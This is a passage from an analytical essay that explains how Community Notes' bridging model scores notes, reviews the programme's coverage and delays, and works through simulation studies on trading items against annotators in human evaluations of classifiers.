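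The model learns viewpoints from the ratings alone, by giving similar values of *f*ᵤ to people who tend to like the same notes. It has no data on anyone's politics. To fit the model, the system minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is .15 times the square of each of *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ, but only .03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on viewpoints is a fifth as heavy, the model uses them to explain as much of the ratings as it can before it raises a note's own score. X shows the note if *i*ₙ reaches .40 and rates it unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −.08 or lower. Notes in between keep the label "Needs More Ratings".

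Suppose *μ* is .2, all annotators are equally lenient, and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If we hold those values fixed and apply the penalty to each rating, four notes with ten ratings each get these scores.

| Note | Helpful ratings from camp +1 | Helpful ratings from camp −1 | Share helpful | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | no ratings | 100% | .13 | No |
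| 2 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | .25 | No |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | .52 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | .70 | Yes |

Note 1's ratings are .8 above the general tendency. The model attributes .65 of this to the note's viewpoint and only .13 to the note itself, because everyone who liked the note was in the same camp. Viewpoint can't explain Note 4's ratings, because a viewpoint that pleased one camp would have put off the other. Notes 2 and 3 have the same share of helpful ratings, but only Note 3 has support from both camps. Birdwatch's previous rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have shown Note 1 and hidden Note 3.

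Although nobody has to choose a jury, the method still excludes people. In the 2022 version, the system ran the model once, dropped annotators whose early ratings had matched fewer than 66% of the resulting verdicts, and ran it again. Together with a similar check on people who wrote poor notes, this removed about half of the annotators and ratings. Like some of the models of annotator reliability, this filter may exclude careful people because their views are unusual. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) criticises the model for giving the remaining annotators equal influence after adjusting for ideology. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites evidence that even a small fraction of poor annotators can keep helpful notes from appearing.

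Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on users outside the programme. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. More people found the model's notes helpful than those chosen by the simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

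The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose between eight algorithms, and the best of several results is usually inflated a little by chance. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included some notes that scored too low for Twitter to show. The method narrows the partisan gap but doesn't close it, since nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found those notes helpful.

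### Coverage and delay

Most notes never appear because they require agreement between opponents. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analysed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X showed 10.0% of them, but 30.2% of those later disappeared as their status changed, leaving 7.0%. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X showed 8.9% of the notes that people wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, and 18.0% of those by AI writers, which it had recently begun to allow.

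R Street Institute blames a shortage of ratings. Among notes that reached a verdict of helpful or unhelpful, 68.5% of the human-written ones and 88.8% of the AI-written ones were rated helpful. Those figures imply that only about 13% of human notes and 20% of AI notes ever reached a verdict. But the label "Needs More Ratings" is misleading, because it also covers notes that have plenty of ratings but that raters disagree about. Notes 1 and 2 would both keep that label. More ratings from the other camp might get Note 1 rated helpful, but Note 2 already has some, and they are all negative. The 68.5% and 88.8% rates leave out the notes that raters disagree about, so they overstate how many notes would appear if everyone rated more.

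Community notes are short of ratings. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, found that 1.59 times as many notes arrived in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. AI writers will probably make the shortage worse, since they can produce notes much faster than people can rate them.

Low coverage is a problem if the missing notes were needed, and one recent check suggests that many were. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, looked for notes on posts with false claims about the US midterm elections. It found notes on only 13 posts and said that 93.1% of the claims had none, which implies a sample of roughly 190 posts. The figures don't show whether nobody wrote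 a note, too few people rated it or the two sides disagreed about it. Each would need a different remedy, and the last is a drawback of the method itself.

Notes also arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours, whereas a typical post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. If reposts tail off exponentially, about 87% of them happen before a note that arrives at 18.1 hours. For health claims, rating accounts for less than half of the wait. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before it gets a verdict.

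Reusing notes when a claim comes back can save time. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims with helpful notes on X and searched for them on Bluesky, a rival network. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 matches between a claim and a post. In 48% of those matches, the note already existed when the post appeared. Their automated system attached the right note 72.6% of the time. But people also disagree about whether an old note fits a new post. When two annotators judged a sample of the system's matches, their agreement was low (kappa = .30) before they discussed their answers, partly because of simple reading errors.

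A comment filter could use the same rule as Community Notes and remove a comment only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is toxic. Few people would object to its removals, and a reclaimed slur that offends only outsiders would stay up. But a coded insult that only its targets recognise would also stay up, because an objection from one side counts as a difference of viewpoint even when that side is right. This caution suits Community Notes better than a filter, since a post without a note looks the same as before, while an insult that stays up keeps reaching the person it was aimed at.

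## Simulation studies: how many items and annotators an evaluation needs

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 ratings to find out how often people agree with its comment filter. It could show 1,000 comments to one annotator each, or 100 comments to ten annotators each.

### The variance of an average score

Count a rating as 1 if the annotator agrees with the filter's decision and 0 otherwise. We can break each rating down as

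rating = overall average + item effect + annotator effect + residual

The item effect is positive for comments on which most people agree with the filter, and the annotator effect is positive for people who agree with most of its decisions. The residual covers everything else, including careless mistakes and a person's particular reaction to a particular comment.

Averaging *n* independent values divides their variance by *n*. So if *N* comments get *K* ratings each, and *M* annotators share the work equally,

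variance of the average = item variance / *N* + annotator variance / *M* + residual variance / (*N* × *K*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the item and residual terms for a language model that answers each test question *K* times.

Leaving annotator variance aside for now, suppose the item variance is .04 and the residual variance is .16, which would fit a filter that annotators agree with about 72% of the time. With 1,000 comments rated once, the variance of the average is .04 / 1,000 + .16 / 1,000, or .0002. With 100 comments rated ten times, it is .04 / 100 + .16 / 1,000, or .00056. The standard errors are 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points. Both plans use 1,000 ratings, so the residual term is the same, but the second plan samples fewer comments. If comments are free and annotators don't differ in leniency, spreading the same number of ratings over more comments never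 makes the average less precise.

### When the answer reverses

Unlike comments, which are nearly free, chest X-rays cost money to obtain. If preparing an item costs as much as *c* ratings, the formula gives the lowest variance when *K* = √(*c* × residual variance / item variance). In this example *K* is 2√*c*, so if an item costs as much as 25 ratings, ten ratings per item is best. In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) similarly found that repeated labels for training data gave a considerable advantage once the items themselves cost something, especially when the extra labels went to the items whose labels were most uncertain.

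The team may also want a reliable score for each comment, for instance to find the ones that divide people. The reliability of one comment's average is then

item variance / (item variance + (annotator variance + residual variance) / *K*)

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) applies this kind of formula to ratings of dialogues. With the variances above and no annotator variance, a single rating has a reliability of .2. Reaching .8, a common target, takes 16 annotators per comment, and adding comments doesn't help.

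Finally, annotators do differ in leniency. The table adds an annotator variance of .01 to the example.

| Plan | Annotators | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comments, one rating each | 1 | .0102 | 10.1 points |
| 100 comments, ten ratings each | 10 | .00156 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 comments, one rating each | 10 | .0012 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 comments, one rating each | 1,000 | .00021 | 1.4 points |

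Collecting ten ratings per comment works better than collecting one if the single ratings all come from the same person. The advantage comes from having ten people, so the team can keep it with one rating per comment by giving each person 100 different comments.

### Majority votes on close items

The calculation so far treats each rating as a separate score. A team that scores its filter against majority labels also risks using wrong labels, because small panels often miss the majority view. If 60% of people hold the majority view on a comment, one annotator gives the minority label 40% of the time, a majority vote of five does so 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 15%. Larger majorities are much easier to detect. When 70% of people agree, a vote of five is wrong 16% of the time, and when 90% agree, less than 1%.

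Despite these error rates, one label per item is best when the aim is to pick the more accurate of two binary classifiers, as Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice*. Suppose every comment splits people 60 to 40, and two filters disagree on 20% of comments. The better filter sides with the majority on 12% of all comments and the worse one on 8%, a true gap of four points. With 1,000 ratings, the results are roughly as follows.

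| Votes per comment | Comments | Expected gap on the test | Standard error | Chance of picking the better filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points | 71% |
| 5 | 200 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points | 68% |
| 25 | 40 | 2.8 points | 7.1 points | 65% |

Wrong labels shrink the gap, and bigger panels restore part of it. But going from one vote to five makes the gap 1.8 times as large and the standard error 2.2 times as large, so the gap becomes harder to detect. The proof covers large budgets. For small ones, Dorner and Hardt checked billions of combinations by computer and found that one label per item was always best.

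They list several exceptions. A team may need to know the filter's accuracy, not just the ranking. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every comment, a perfect filter scores only 60% against single labels. Items may also be costly, as discussed above. Finally, the theorem can fail if annotators make more errors on the comments that the better classifier gets right.

That last exception matters for toxicity. The theory section compared a filter that makes one mistake on a unanimous comment with a filter that makes two mistakes on 60-to-40 comments. The first is more accurate against majority labels, but the second would score higher on single labels, which measure agreement with a randomly chosen annotator. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the majority's, so for them the single-label ranking is wrong. A team that cares how many people object to its decisions might still prefer the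 second filter.

### Ranking translation systems

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested the trade-off on real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). Professional translators had marked the errors that 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems made in translating 181 documents. Three translators rated every system's version of each document.

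The researchers simulated repeated studies by drawing different subsets of these ratings. To compare two simulated studies, they took every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first and checked whether the second put them in the same order. Their measure of stability, the *stable ranking probability*, is the share of comparisons in which every such pair kept the same order. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The researchers couldn't test large panels of annotators because each document had only three ratings.

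Giving all the systems' versions of a document to the same translator roughly doubled stability for German compared with assigning them without restriction. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains, when two systems share items and judges, the difficulty of the items and the leniency of the judges cancel out of the difference between their scores. Sharing items also narrows the gap between the two budget plans. In the earlier example, if the two systems' item effects have a correlation of .5, the variance of the difference is .00036 with 1,000 comments and .00072 with 100, so the second plan's variance is twice the first's instead of 2.8 times. If both systems did well and badly on exactly the same comments, the two plans would have equal variance.

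Even when the same annotators rate every system, they can prefer different ones. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines a multilingual benchmark of emotional text generation in which the same three annotators rated 290 items. It reports that leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two of three cases, and that one model placed anywhere from first to last. Reaching a reliability of .8 would take 27 annotators. With three, even 500,000 sentences wouldn't be enough, because only adding annotators reduces the variance due to annotators.

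### Simulations that favour more annotators

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a different conclusion. They argue that increasing the number of annotators per item is often more effective than adding items. They trace the custom of collecting three to five labels to research on training models, not on testing them. Their simulation works like this:

1. Fit a probability distribution to a real dataset, and use it to give each simulated item its own probability of each answer.
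2. Draw *K* human answers per item from those probabilities.
3. Draw *K* answers from an ideal system, A, which uses the same probabilities, and *K* from a worse system, B, whose probabilities are mixed with random noise.
4. Score both systems against the human answers.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, and compare the results with simulations in which A and B are equally good.

The simulations covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 annotators per item. The table gives the smallest budget that distinguished A from B at *p* ≤ .05 when noise made up 30% of B's probabilities, and the number of annotators that gave the lowest *p*. The Manhattan distance compares the systems' label shares with the annotators'.

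| Data | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: annotators per item | Manhattan distance: budget | Manhattan distance: annotators per item | Items this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

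For accuracy, one or two annotators were best on four of the five datasets, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. The evidence for large panels comes mostly from scores that use the full spread of answers. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, likewise recommend adding items to test whether a model matches the majority and adding annotators to capture the range of opinion.

The last column shows why evaluators shouldn't copy these designs directly. Eight comments are enough in the simulation because noise affects B on every item. A real filter may handle most comments well but fail on reclaimed slurs, which a test set of eight comments would probably not include. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and didn't check their results by collecting new data.

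Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that whether to add annotators or items also depends on the score when ratings are numerical. More annotators helped most when the score was the average error, and more items helped most when it was the share of items on which A beat B. If A's error on an item is .10 and B's is .12, a new panel might change A's error to .11. That changes the average error, but A still beats B on that item.

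### Modelling annotators' habits

These simulations treat every answer as if it came from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption by resampling real answers instead of drawing from a fitted distribution. One version drew annotators separately for each item, which broke the link between a person's answers to different items. Another drew one panel and used its members' answers to every item, which preserved each person's answering habits.

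On DICES, where all the annotators rated the same 350 conversations, keeping annotators' habits raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 for two scores that compare label shares, but left it at 40 for accuracy. The variance formula explains the direction of the change. When one panel rates everything, *M* equals *K*, so only a larger panel can average out people's habits.

The figure of 100 is imprecise. It was the largest panel the study tried, so the true optimum could be higher, and with a budget of 1,000, a panel that size allows only ten conversations. The simulated systems' answers also come from resampled annotators, so they reflect human habits that a real filter wouldn't have. An ordinary test scores both systems against the same labels, so much of the effect of the annotators' leniency cancels out.

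In the toxicity data, the same five people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings, although one annotator per comment remained best. Treating answers from the same person as independent can therefore make a test look much more reliable than it is.

### Why the studies disagree

Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores. An error in one rating shifts the average slightly, and errors in opposite directions cancel as documents are added. Errors in label shares don't cancel in the same way when the score is a distance, because a distance is never negative.

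Suppose 60% of a large pool of annotators would call each comment toxic. Model A predicts 60% and model B predicts 70%. The table gives the average gap between each model's prediction and the share of the panel that calls a comment toxic.

| Annotators per comment | Model A (correct) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .48 | .46 |
| 5 | .17 | .20 |
| 25 | .08 | .12 |

When panels are small, distances can give the wrong forecast a better score, and adding comments only makes that wrong result more certain. Larger panels fix this by bringing the recorded share closer to 60%. The typical error in that share is 22 points with five annotators, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real data on polarised opinions, where estimates improved only slightly beyond 20 annotators per item.

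Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, so a team that uses it to test predicted splits can still spread its ratings over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) offers some support for this from dialogues labelled for emotion. In all 15 budget settings, spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. In one dataset, the first extra label on an item reduced the forecasting error by .583 and the second by only .221.

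On DICES, the best number of annotators for accuracy was 1 in the 2025 simulation and 40 in the 2026 one. The simulations differ in how they generate answers and add noise, and neither paper tests which difference caused the gap. Until someone does, a team should simulate its own task with pilot data before relying on either number.

### Errors that more ratings can't remove

Homan and colleagues warn that significance tests account for sampling error, but not for bias in who was sampled. Suppose 10% of the group that uses a reclaimed slur call it toxic, while 80% of outsiders do. If a site's readers are split evenly between the two groups, 45% of them would call it toxic, but a panel that is 95% outsiders would give an estimate of 76.5%. With 1,000 annotators, the standard error is only 1.3 points, so the team would be very confident in an estimate more than 30 points too high.

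Asking the wrong question causes the same trouble. Annotators in Kumar and colleagues' survey often didn't mind seeing comments they had rated toxic, so a site couldn't learn which comments its readers want removed even from a million toxicity ratings. A simulation can't detect either mistake, because its target is the recorded answers.

Even Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several annotations per item on a small sample, to check the instructions and decide who should label which items. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, a team could have ten people rate each of 30 comments and explain their ratings, then use the remaining 700 ratings on new comments, one each.
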